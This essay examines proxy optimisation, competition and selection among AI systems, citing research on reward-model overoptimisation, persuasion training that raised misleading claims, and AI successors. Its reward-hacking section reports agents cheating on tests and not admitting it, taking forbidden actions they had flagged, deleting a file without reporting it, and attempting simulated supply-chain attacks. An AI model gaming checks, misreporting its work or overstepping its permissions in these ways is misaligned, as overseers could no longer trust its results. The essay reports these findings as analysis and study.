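The hospital's numbers are made up, but the pattern is more general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, pursuing any incomplete proxy for long enough makes people worse off, with no limit to how much worse.

In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and every feature uses some of them. The person gives an AI an objective that rewards only J of the features, where J is smaller than L, and then leaves it alone. The AI keeps improving its score until it is as close as possible to the maximum.

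The theorem also needs a condition on what people want. For any level of well-being u, the set of possible worlds at least that good must be *compact*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The hospital meets this condition, because no amount of extra treatment makes up for a complete lack of care. When this condition holds, the AI will eventually bring well-being to or below any given level, however low, provided that one of the ignored features can fall far enough.

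The proof starts with the world that has the highest proxy score among all those at least as good as u. Taking a little from an ignored feature and using the resources to increase a rewarded one raises the proxy score, so this world never has the highest score overall. An AI that gets close enough to the highest possible score must therefore produce a world worse than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this damage is no longer guaranteed without compactness.

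Several of these assumptions can be challenged, including the assumption that the ignored feature can fall a long way. If the law required the hospital to spend at least 2 units on care, the worst possible outcome would be the third row, which is no worse than the start. Minimum standards are crude, but they protect people even from an optimizer that nobody can outwit, as long as it can't evade them.

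The model also assumes fixed resources, which leaves out the main way technology has done good, by producing more of everything. With care at 0.1 units, the hospital could still match its best result by treating more patients, but that would take 250 units of treatment, or about 25 times the original staff. With care at 0.01 units, it would take about 250 times the original staff. Growth can therefore make up for neglect if care stops falling at some level above zero. The theorem also describes the eventual outcome but not when it happens, and real systems may stop long before then.

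### Changing the target in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask what happens if the person can change the objective at regular intervals or switch the AI off. This setup is probably the closest to a formal version of the claim that technology turned out well because people kept adjusting it.

In the worst case, trial and error doesn't help at all. Before the first check, an AI might destroy a huge amount of an ignored feature for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. The only safe choice is then to switch the AI off immediately, which achieves nothing. The paper therefore assumes that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it takes from ignored features only what it needs to increase the rewarded ones.

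One method works with an efficient AI. At each check, the person works out how much well-being an extra unit of resources would add through each feature, and puts the J features that would add the most into the objective. At the start, an extra unit adds well-being at a rate of 0.5 through numbers treated and 0.125 through care, so the managers should reward numbers treated. When resources are split evenly, the two rates are equal and the managers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every step makes people better off, as long as the AI doesn't change the world too much between checks.

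The guarantee depends on people being able to react in time and on the AI not interfering when they try to change its objective. Earlier technology usually met both conditions. Steam engines took decades to spread, and although some boiler owners tried to stop engineers from fitting safety valves, the boilers themselves could not interfere.

Trial and error also depends on people being able to add the features they care about to the objective. The model limits how many features they can include at once, but not which ones. In practice, some may be impossible to include. In the paper's example, a system recommends content online, and people care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The best system in the example scores 5 on each, for a total of 20, while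 one that pursues only the first two scores about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the others, for a total of about 14.1. If well-being became the most urgent of the four, the designers would know this but have no way to add it to the objective.

### How wrong can a measure be?

In the hospital example, the proxy leaves out care completely. Katja Grace, who researches the long-term effects of AI, doubts that AI trained on human examples would make such a large mistake. She writes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs of faces hardly ever do. An AI that learned what people value from examples might likewise include everything, but in slightly wrong proportions.

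Counting care in the objective makes a big difference, even if its weight is wrong. Suppose the hospital's objective gives care 40% of the weight instead of the correct 50%. An AI that maximizes this objective perfectly chooses a 6–4 split, for a value of 3.18, close to the best possible 3.22. Even if care gets only 20% of the weight, patients end up no worse off than they started.

But some small errors have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for objectives that slightly reward a means as if it were an end. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for curing a patient, but each cure uses up its funds, and raising more takes 50 days. The designers also mistakenly give it 5 points for each day it holds on to the money. Curing patients earns about 2 points a day and holding the money earns 5, so the AI never cures anyone, even though a day of holding money is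 worth only a twentieth as much as a cure. People make the same mistake, which is one reason charities can end up devoted to fundraising.

There is also some experimental evidence on objectives learned from examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large AI model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then optimized text to score well with the imitators. The stand-in's ratings rose at first, then fell with further optimization while the imitators' ratings kept rising. This is the same pattern as in the hospital case, and it appeared even though nobody had deliberately left anything out. With larger imitators and more examples, the stand-in's ratings rose higher before they fell, which supports Grace's view that better learning helps.

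An obvious precaution is to stop optimizing early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several earlier papers that suggest limiting how hard a system optimizes. For the hospital, this means leaving the split near the middle, which requires someone to know where the middle is.

### What correction needs

Outside these models, people can correct a harm only if they are able to see it, they notice it before it becomes irreversible, and someone has the power to act. For decades, few people could clearly see the harm from leaded petrol.

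In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described why it is hard to time changes to a technology, a problem now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*. While a technology is new, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust from untarred roads. Smog, traffic deaths and car-dependent suburbs came later.

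To deal with this, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to change and keeping alternatives available, so that mistakes do less damage. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. The mathematician John von Neumann had taken a similar view in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes. Von Neumann thought most first guesses about the effects of new technology were wrong, and that the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

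AI is in some ways easier to correct than a car. A developer can withdraw a faulty update faster than a car maker can recall a faulty car. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that praised almost everything users told it, including some terrible ideas. OpenAI later said one cause was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a proxy that rewards flattery. Users noticed at once, and the company began to withdraw the update within days.

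Four months later OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o altogether. By then many users had grown attached to it, and they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers, again within days. In less than a year and a half, the model had gone from being new to being hard to remove. (The flattery was also unusually easy to see, because the people it affected were reading it.)

### Goals that are easy to measure

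Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how the harm could become invisible. The first of its two parts doesn't assume that any AI system plots against anyone. It starts from the observation that trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and see which ones work. But nobody can easily measure whether a message helped Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. For goals like that, people mostly rely on careful reasoning.

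AI makes trial and error far more powerful. Unless it improves the pursuit of hard-to-measure goals equally fast, society's ability to reduce reported crime, for instance, will improve faster than its ability to prevent crime. At first these would be much the same, since the easiest way to get fewer reports is to have fewer crimes. Later it might be easier to discourage people from reporting crimes, or to make them feel safe when they aren't.

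Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and fix them with better measures and special rules. But as the systems become more complicated, finding fixes would take AI and trial and error, and people would judge those fixes by another easy measure. The systems would also have reason to work against any fix that lowered their scores. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

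Christiano offered this as a story about how things could happen. Its most doubtful step is the assumption that AI will stay much better at easy-to-measure goals than at hard-to-measure ones. Modern language models learn partly from people's judgements about whether an answer is honest or useful, which is an attempt to train them on hard-to-measure goals. But those judgements are still only a proxy, because a tired reader may mistake a dishonest answer for an honest one.

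The story also shows how an optimizer differs from an ordinary hazard. Lead did nothing to conceal its harm, which stayed hidden because people failed to look or had reasons not to. If an AI's score depends on people's complaints, anything that prevents complaints will raise its score, so hiding the harm can work as well as removing it.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn from what an audience likes. (Online writers use Moloch, the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.) They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news. Another AI model simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between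 two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's comments.

The table shows the results for that variant. The first column of figures shows how often the trained model's text beat the untrained model's, and the other two show how often another AI model found a misleading claim in the text.

| Task | Model | Contests won | Misleading before | Misleading after |
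|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product details didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Real people who were shown Llama's product descriptions chose the trained model's version 56% of the time, so the improvement in persuasion wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

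The changes are mostly small, though. After training, Llama wrote about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deception that appear together in the abstract come from different training methods. The results were also weaker when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, sex, education and income instead of by a short biography. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation on average didn't. Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training, so popularity and honesty don't always conflict.

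The experiment also left out most of what corrects salespeople. The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, so they never found out that a case advertised as silicone wasn't. Real buyers return things, write angry reviews and occasionally sue. El and Zou tested selection by people who can't see the harm, which is how much of advertising and politics works, but not all of it.

### Agents that cheat

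AI agents sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is the best current evidence of how capable optimizers respond to imperfect checks.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing regular measurements of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model 25 ordinary tasks several times over and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which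 also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for cheating in tests of hacking skills. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five of the leading models tested cheated without being told to, and most did not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in its written reasoning, then carried them out. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its results as minimum figures because that model may have missed some cases.

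Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 34% after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. Agents that had seen a successful cheat also cheated more on a new problem, with 70% doing so compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

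This is a problem for trial and error, which depends on failures discouraging others from repeating them. News of an exploding boiler makes other engineers more careful, but many of Vaid's agents seem to have taken news of a failed cheat as a suggestion to cheat. The remedy may be as simple as removing rejected work from the shared record, but someone has to know that it's needed.

So far the harm has usually been easy to repair. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. It rates nearly four-fifths of the reported incidents as causing no damage or damage that users could easily undo, and 3.4% as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cover only problems that users noticed, which matters here because trial and error depends on people noticing errors.

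### Is checking easier than doing?

People don't need to be as good as an AI to correct it if checking work is easier than doing it, as it often is. Most of the people who corrected past technology couldn't have invented it. Someone who couldn't design a gas burner can still read a carbon monoxide alarm, and a passenger who can't fly a plane can tell whether it landed.

Experts can still judge AI's research, at least in their own fields. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Those researchers had already spent months on the same questions, so the test was about as favourable to human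 checkers as it could be.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The list can't include incidents that nobody found, but it does show that in many cases people fail to catch agents because they aren't looking.

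Checking is harder when the only way to test something is to wait. If a drug causes cancer after twenty years, finding out could take twenty years, however clever the checker is. Animal tests and better theory may shorten the wait, but they are again proxies for the drug's long-term effect on people.

Checks also become less reliable when an optimizer searches for whatever passes them. Suppose a safety inspector wrongly approves one in every thousand dangerous designs. If a firm submits a dangerous design by mistake, it has a 0.1% chance of passing. If an AI generates 5,000 dangerous designs and tries them all on a copy of the inspector's test, the chance that at least one passes is more than 99%. The inspector is as accurate as before, but the 0.1% error rate was measured on designs that nobody had selected for their ability to pass. A firm could cause this unintentionally by rewarding its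 AI for getting designs approved.

Some checks are much harder to exploit because they leave almost nothing to judgement. Where those don't exist, researchers can set traps to detect cheating. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and AI judges can miss cheating, so the benchmark deliberately includes loopholes in its programming tasks. Software then records automatically whether an agent uses one. This reliably measures how often agents use the planted loopholes, but not ones that nobody thought of.

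### AI that finds human errors

AI can also improve error correction, because people make many mistakes. For example, an AI checker might have exposed the main error in the industry's research on leaded petrol decades earlier. Many harms last because nobody has the time or money to look for them, and cheap expert work from AI would help with both.

But people would have to recognise when the AI was right and they were wrong. If they disagreed about a calculation in physics, they could probably find out, because it has a definite answer and both sides can check the working line by line. If they disagreed about whether a new kind of school was good for children, the experts and the AI might go on disagreeing, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the AI was right.

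An AI also has to notice when the information it receives is faulty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which agents study how heat moves through an unknown material, using a simulator that may contain errors they aren't told about. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their normal settings. The ability to catch such errors is therefore new and so far limited to the strongest models, which are also the hardest for people to check.

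### Does cheating respond to effort?

The wide variation in cheating rates is the most encouraging part of the figures. In Gray Swan's tests, the strongest models mostly cheat least, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable result of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Companies appear to have noticed a fault and reduced it by ordinary trial and error, for commercial reasons and without any plan for AI as a whole. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on them.

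Progress isn't steady, however. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took forbidden actions in simulated tests more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Two months later, Astra's successor came first in Gray Swan's ranking. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests are different, but a company that looked at only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

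The cheating rate fell nearly 80-fold, from 62.8% to 0.8%, but if people give AI 80 times as many tasks, there will be about as much cheating as before. AISI warns that even at a constant rate, cheating by more capable models could be harder to detect and do more harm. The measured rate is also a proxy for how much models cheat. Companies can lower it by making models that cheat less or, without meaning to, by making models whose cheating the tests don't catch. Nobody can tell which happened from Gray Swan's figures, or from anyone else's unless the tests improve at least as fast as the models.

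## Does competition favour what people value?

Competition for customers is probably one reason AI companies have reduced cheating by their agents. This pressure worked because the customers were people who could take their money elsewhere. If AI systems did most of the buying, managing and fighting, whatever grew fastest or won most often would spread, whether or not anybody valued it.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The term doesn't cover firms competing under rules that somebody chose for a purpose. An evolutionary future needn't be bad. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming, which made early farmers shorter and sicker but which few people today would want to undo.

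### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that past progress is a poor guide to the future. He also described two ways competition could keep making the world more complex and productive while removing everything people care about.

In one scenario, people learn to scan a brain and run it as software. These "uploads" can copy themselves and rent parts of other minds. An upload that is bad at arithmetic rents an arithmetic module, then a language module, and finally an executive module that studies its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that do everything themselves lose ground to those that outsource, and eventually modules may replace the uploads entirely. The economy could then be full of structures far more intelligent than people, but if none of them were conscious, nobody would enjoy the wealth they produced.

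In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. People love jokes, games, music and friendship because a taste for such things helped their ancestors survive and have children. That taste may not keep helping, and competition might instead favour non-stop drudgery aimed at tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Artificial minds might still need to show off, for example by writing poetry to prove their ability, but Bostrom doubts it. A peacock's tail works as a display because a sickly peacock couldn't grow one. Much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, though, and software doesn't need mates. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, much as a bank checks a customer's statements instead of judging their wealth by an expensive watch. And many displays that take effort or risk, such as gang violence, have no value in themselves.

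Losing the competition can mean dying out or merely falling behind. Suppose music lovers and workaholics start with equal wealth. The workaholics reinvest nearly everything, and their wealth grows by 5% a year. The music lovers take time off, and theirs grows by 4%. After 100 years the music lovers are about 50 times as rich as they were, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 50% to 28%. After 500 years it is below 1%. This is relative disempowerment, and someone who only wants the music lovers to live well might not mind it. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because the workaholics would use up space and matter that could have supported better lives.

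### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom gives several reasons why a free market might not preserve music lovers, even if people valued them and could pay for them to exist. The workaholics could become powerful enough to rob the music lovers, or to lobby for laws that took their wealth. Some music lovers would become workaholics over the generations, so their numbers would shrink unless as many workaholics became music lovers. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might want music lovers to exist in the distant future, but each might spend the money on something else because no single contribution would make much difference.

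Banning workaholics wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would happily become workaholics, and others would turn into them as they learned and changed. Preventing that could require a society where nobody was allowed to experiment. Bostrom prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of mind that people value. But countries compete too, so one that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually lose to them, or abandon the policy once defeat looked likely.

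He concludes that only a *singleton* could do it, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It might do very little beyond protecting its own basic rules.

Bostrom claims only that a singleton would be the remedy if either scenario were the default, not that either one is. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. The weakest step in the argument is probably the inference that a country that grows more slowly will lose. It is in danger only if its rivals can turn their extra wealth into a successful attack. Western Europeans work far fewer hours than Americans and have not been conquered as a result, though a few decades are too short to settle the matter.

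### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi allows for that possibility. A world government could forbid practices that are profitable but unwanted, or states could agree to avoid them, as they did with CFCs. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farming had spread across the mainland, because farmers couldn't easily reach them.

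Agreements can sometimes work without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the sea into numbered spots. Each fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves. Agreements between states are harder to enforce. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and divide the disputed land 60–40 to avoid fighting. The stronger country now has more land and can make new demands next year. Assadi thinks technology might help, for instance if both sides build machines to enforce a treaty, but it might equally help people cheat.

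If an evolutionary future is certain unless one of these conditions holds, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

The three chances are linked, because states' failure to form a world government is some evidence that they are bad at cooperating. Someone who puts each chance at 20% and treats them as independent gets 0.8%, which seems small enough to ignore, but 20%, 50% and 60% give 6%. The result is only a lower limit, since a world government might exist and still choose nothing. These numbers are invented. Assadi offers none, and claims only that ruling the possibility out takes a lot of confidence about the distant future.

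Recent history may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries have survived despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably makes them poorer. Assadi suggests that technology changes too fast for competition to eliminate practices like this. By the time a better practice starts to win, the conditions that favoured it have gone. If technological progress ever stopped, competition would have enough time to eliminate such practices.

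### The case for patience

Paul Christiano reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom in a 2013 essay, *Why might the future be good?* He compared two accounts of how a good future could come about. In the first, people pursue their own interests under sensible laws and in working markets, and get happier as they get richer. In the second, people who want the world to go well deliberately make it so. The priority under the first account is to keep society running smoothly, while what future people value matters far more under the second.

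Christiano thought that most of the value would come from deliberate effort, and that competition wouldn't eliminate it. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. The kinder agent has every reason to compete just as hard, then use what it wins for its own goal. Because the two behave alike until they have won, selection favours neither.

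Evolution still produced a lot of selfishness. Christiano's explanation is that animals don't plan far ahead, so those that survived were the ones with a direct appetite for food, sex and status. Parents also can't copy their values into their children, just as founders of charities can't copy theirs into new staff. An AI might overcome both limits by planning for centuries and making exact copies of itself, goals included.

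Selection would then favour patient people. An investor who spends little ends up richer than one who spends freely, whatever each wants to buy, so the people with the most influence in a thousand years would be those who now care what happens then. Christiano expected people's wishes for the distant future to be fairly decent, and much closer to the morals they profess than to their everyday behaviour. He guessed that a compromise among all these wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse.

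He also suspected that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources, because selfish people have little reason to create large, happy populations. That would require altruists to do more than 99 times as much good with each unit of resources as everyone else does. This is plausible if everyone else fills space with unconscious machinery, but much less plausible if they mostly build pleasant lives for themselves.

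Bostrom's music lovers lose the competition because they want music now, whereas Christiano's planners would give up music until the competition ended and then return to it. This plan works only if the competition does end, or at least eases enough for a winner to relax. Otherwise the planners would work forever and be indistinguishable from Bostrom's drudges.

In the comments on the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people would have to build these faithful planners soon, while they still had decent values to put into them. He added that many AI researchers seemed to prefer systems made from a jumble of rules of thumb, and that faithful planners might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, which his essay hadn't addressed. He thought people would probably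 manage it, but put the chance above 50% but not at 90%. He conceded less on efficiency, arguing that a competitor that can't reason about the future is weak in the long run and can win only through something irreversible, such as killing everyone else, though that is a rather large exception.

An AI with goals unrelated to human values could also be as patient as humans. This may be partly why, a year later, Christiano described the arrival of non-human values as probably bad.

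### A model of competing values

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examined Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to track how groups grow or shrink as shares of a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group that spreads faster than average increases its share, whether it spreads by having children, making copies or persuading people.

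Crawford calls people who care strongly about the far future *longtermists*, and those who also roughly share Christiano's values *aligned* longtermists. Suppose aligned longtermists are 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.1, while everyone else cares mostly about the near future and spreads at a rate of 1. With only two groups, the logarithm of the odds (the aligned share x divided by everyone else's share) rises in a straight line:

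ln (x ÷ (1 − x)) = ln (1 ÷ 99) + 0.1t

With a 10% advantage, the aligned longtermists grow from 1% of the population (odds of 1 to 99) to 5% (1 to 19) in ln(99 ÷ 19) ÷ 0.1, or about 16.5 steps. Crawford's text gives 7, which doesn't fit the equation. Reaching half the population takes about 46 steps. Crawford suggests that a step could be a year or a decade, so this could take 460 years. His figures for a 50% advantage are right, with the group reaching 10% of the population in about 5 steps and 60% in 10.

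A constant advantage always wins eventually, however small it is. But a small one takes so long to win that something else may determine the future first.

Next, Crawford adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The aligned longtermists start at 1% and spread at 1.5, and everyone else still spreads at 1. Solving the equation gives these shares.

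| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The aligned longtermists' share rises at each of the first eight steps, so they could easily think they were winning. By step 20 their share has fallen almost to its starting level, and the fanatics have nearly everything.

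Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage for good. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading fastest. At each step, one spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8, so each averages 0.92. Aligned longtermists who spread at a steady 1.5 come out ahead, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are. Movements that grow quickly and then collapse may therefore matter less than they seem to at the time.

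A larger group doesn't necessarily have more influence, either. Fanatics may seize power that a larger and more scrupulous group wouldn't, though scrupulous people may also find it easier to cooperate. People who care about the far future might avoid drastic action for fear of mistakes, while a politician who thinks only about next year can still start something that lasts for centuries. Crawford acknowledges that nobody knows how to estimate the rates in the model. But it does expose a gap in Christiano's argument, because patience helps a group win whatever its goals are.

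### Selection among AI systems

Selection could shape AI well before any of these distant futures. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, makes copies and differs in how well it spreads. Companies will run many kinds of AI system, copy the ones that do well and drop the rest. An AI generation might last minutes, compared with decades for a human generation.

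Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has every option the law-abiding one has, plus some illegal ones. It should therefore earn at least as much, and other companies will be tempted to copy it. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour AI systems that deceive people, gather power and avoid being switched off. He calls such traits *selfish* without implying a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build cleverer AI systems that are harder to understand. That counts as selfish because it leaves people with less control, even if everyone involved meant well.

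However, which traits spread depends on what the environment rewards. People turned wolves into dogs, for example, by keeping the friendly ones. Suppose breaking a rule would earn an AI $100,000, with a 5% chance of discovery. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $50,000, so a less scrupulous AI makes money by breaking the rule. If the fine is $3 million, the expected cost is $150,000, so a sensible AI obeys the law whatever its instructions, and the less scrupulous AI loses its advantage. Having fewer options can even help. A negotiator known to be incapable of lying is believed, and may win contracts that a more flexible rival loses.

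The cheating rates published so far don't fit a simple version of Hendrycks's argument, since the strongest models mostly cheat least. But people are still choosing between those models, and they can't select against cheating they don't notice. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing where rules are weak, discovery is unlikely and the buyer is another AI. He doesn't consider the outcome inevitable, and suggests countering it through AI design and through institutions that reward cooperation.

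### Can good values copy a winning strategy?

Christiano thought that kind agents could compete as hard as anyone, while Hendrycks thinks that scruples put agents at a disadvantage. A 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps explain when each is right.

Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race, in which both sides spend heavily on weapons and would be better off if neither did. Both therefore have a reason to agree to stop. The second is competition that favours one set of values over another. Agreement helps much less there, because the side with the advantage likes things as they are.

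Christiano calls the idea that good values rarely face such a disadvantage the *strategy-stealing assumption*. An AI whose goal is to fill space with happy lives can do exactly what an AI whose goal is to fill it with paperclips does, until they use the resources they have gathered. If the assumption holds, human workers might become useless without human values losing out, just as parents can hire a guard stronger than they are to protect their children.

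Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% sooner. Agents that want to do something with the galaxy can't copy that. They also can't strike a deal with the locust to go slower, because it wants to burn galaxies.

It is easier to imagine milder handicaps for decent agents. They may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause great suffering, and they may have fragile humans to protect. They may also stop to ask whether they are making a terrible mistake while a less thoughtful rival presses on. Hendrycks's law-abiding AI has a handicap of this sort, and being patient does not remove it.

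Carlsmith admitted that it is somewhat unfair to pick the most dangerous rival from every conceivable set of values, because real competition may never produce a locust. Attacking across space might also be too difficult for a locust ever to take a galaxy that someone else already held. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith was more struck by how confident people are about warfare in space.

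A world of locusts might not be worthless, either. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If consciousness comes with being an intelligent agent that can reflect on itself, they would also be conscious. Carlsmith compared such a world with nature today, which some people love and others find appalling. He thought the best futures would need firm limits on competition, even though the power to impose them is itself frightening.

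### Good for whom?

Some people who work on AI think, roughly, that it might not matter if humans lost to AIs that were conscious, curious and inventive. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued in a 2023 talk that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should plan for this without fear. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children". The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella uses the term *worthy successor* for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it determine the future.

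The economist Robin Hanson likewise thinks of advanced AI systems as a kind of descendant, because they will have grown out of human culture. He points out that our biological descendants would also end up with values we found strange. A medieval peasant would be horrified by much of modern life, but most people today don't consider that a reason to have prevented it.

Bostrom argues that outcompeting humans wouldn't make a successor valuable. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than they were, but that wouldn't make the outcome good. He sees no basic moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon, but he fears that competition would produce machines with no conscious experience.

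This is a good answer to the view that might makes right, but not to the view that AI successors will be worthy because they will understand more, feel more or treat one another better. Anyone who holds the second view still has to explain why competition would favour those qualities. There is no accepted test for whether a machine feels anything, so a developer who wanted to build a worthy successor couldn't yet check whether they had succeeded, and a rival in a hurry might not try to build one.

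Another difficulty is what happens to the people alive now. Parents generally welcome children, but they don't expect their children to displace them. Hanson answers that humans could retire comfortably on their investments while machines ran the economy, though property rights would have to survive. He also argues, in *the past and future of good and evil*, that early human norms served mainly to hold down competition. People were expected to share, and not to hit, threaten or brag, which allowed larger groups to live together. If successors are to be worthy because they carry on human culture, those limits on competition seem an important part of it to pass on.

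People who disagree about the moral value of AI successors could also disagree about whether technology had stayed beneficial. If machines that seemed happy displaced humans and filled the galaxy, someone who cares only about humans would consider that a failure. Someone who cares about any mind that can feel might consider it the best thing that ever happened, provided the machines really were happy.

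### How narrow is the target?

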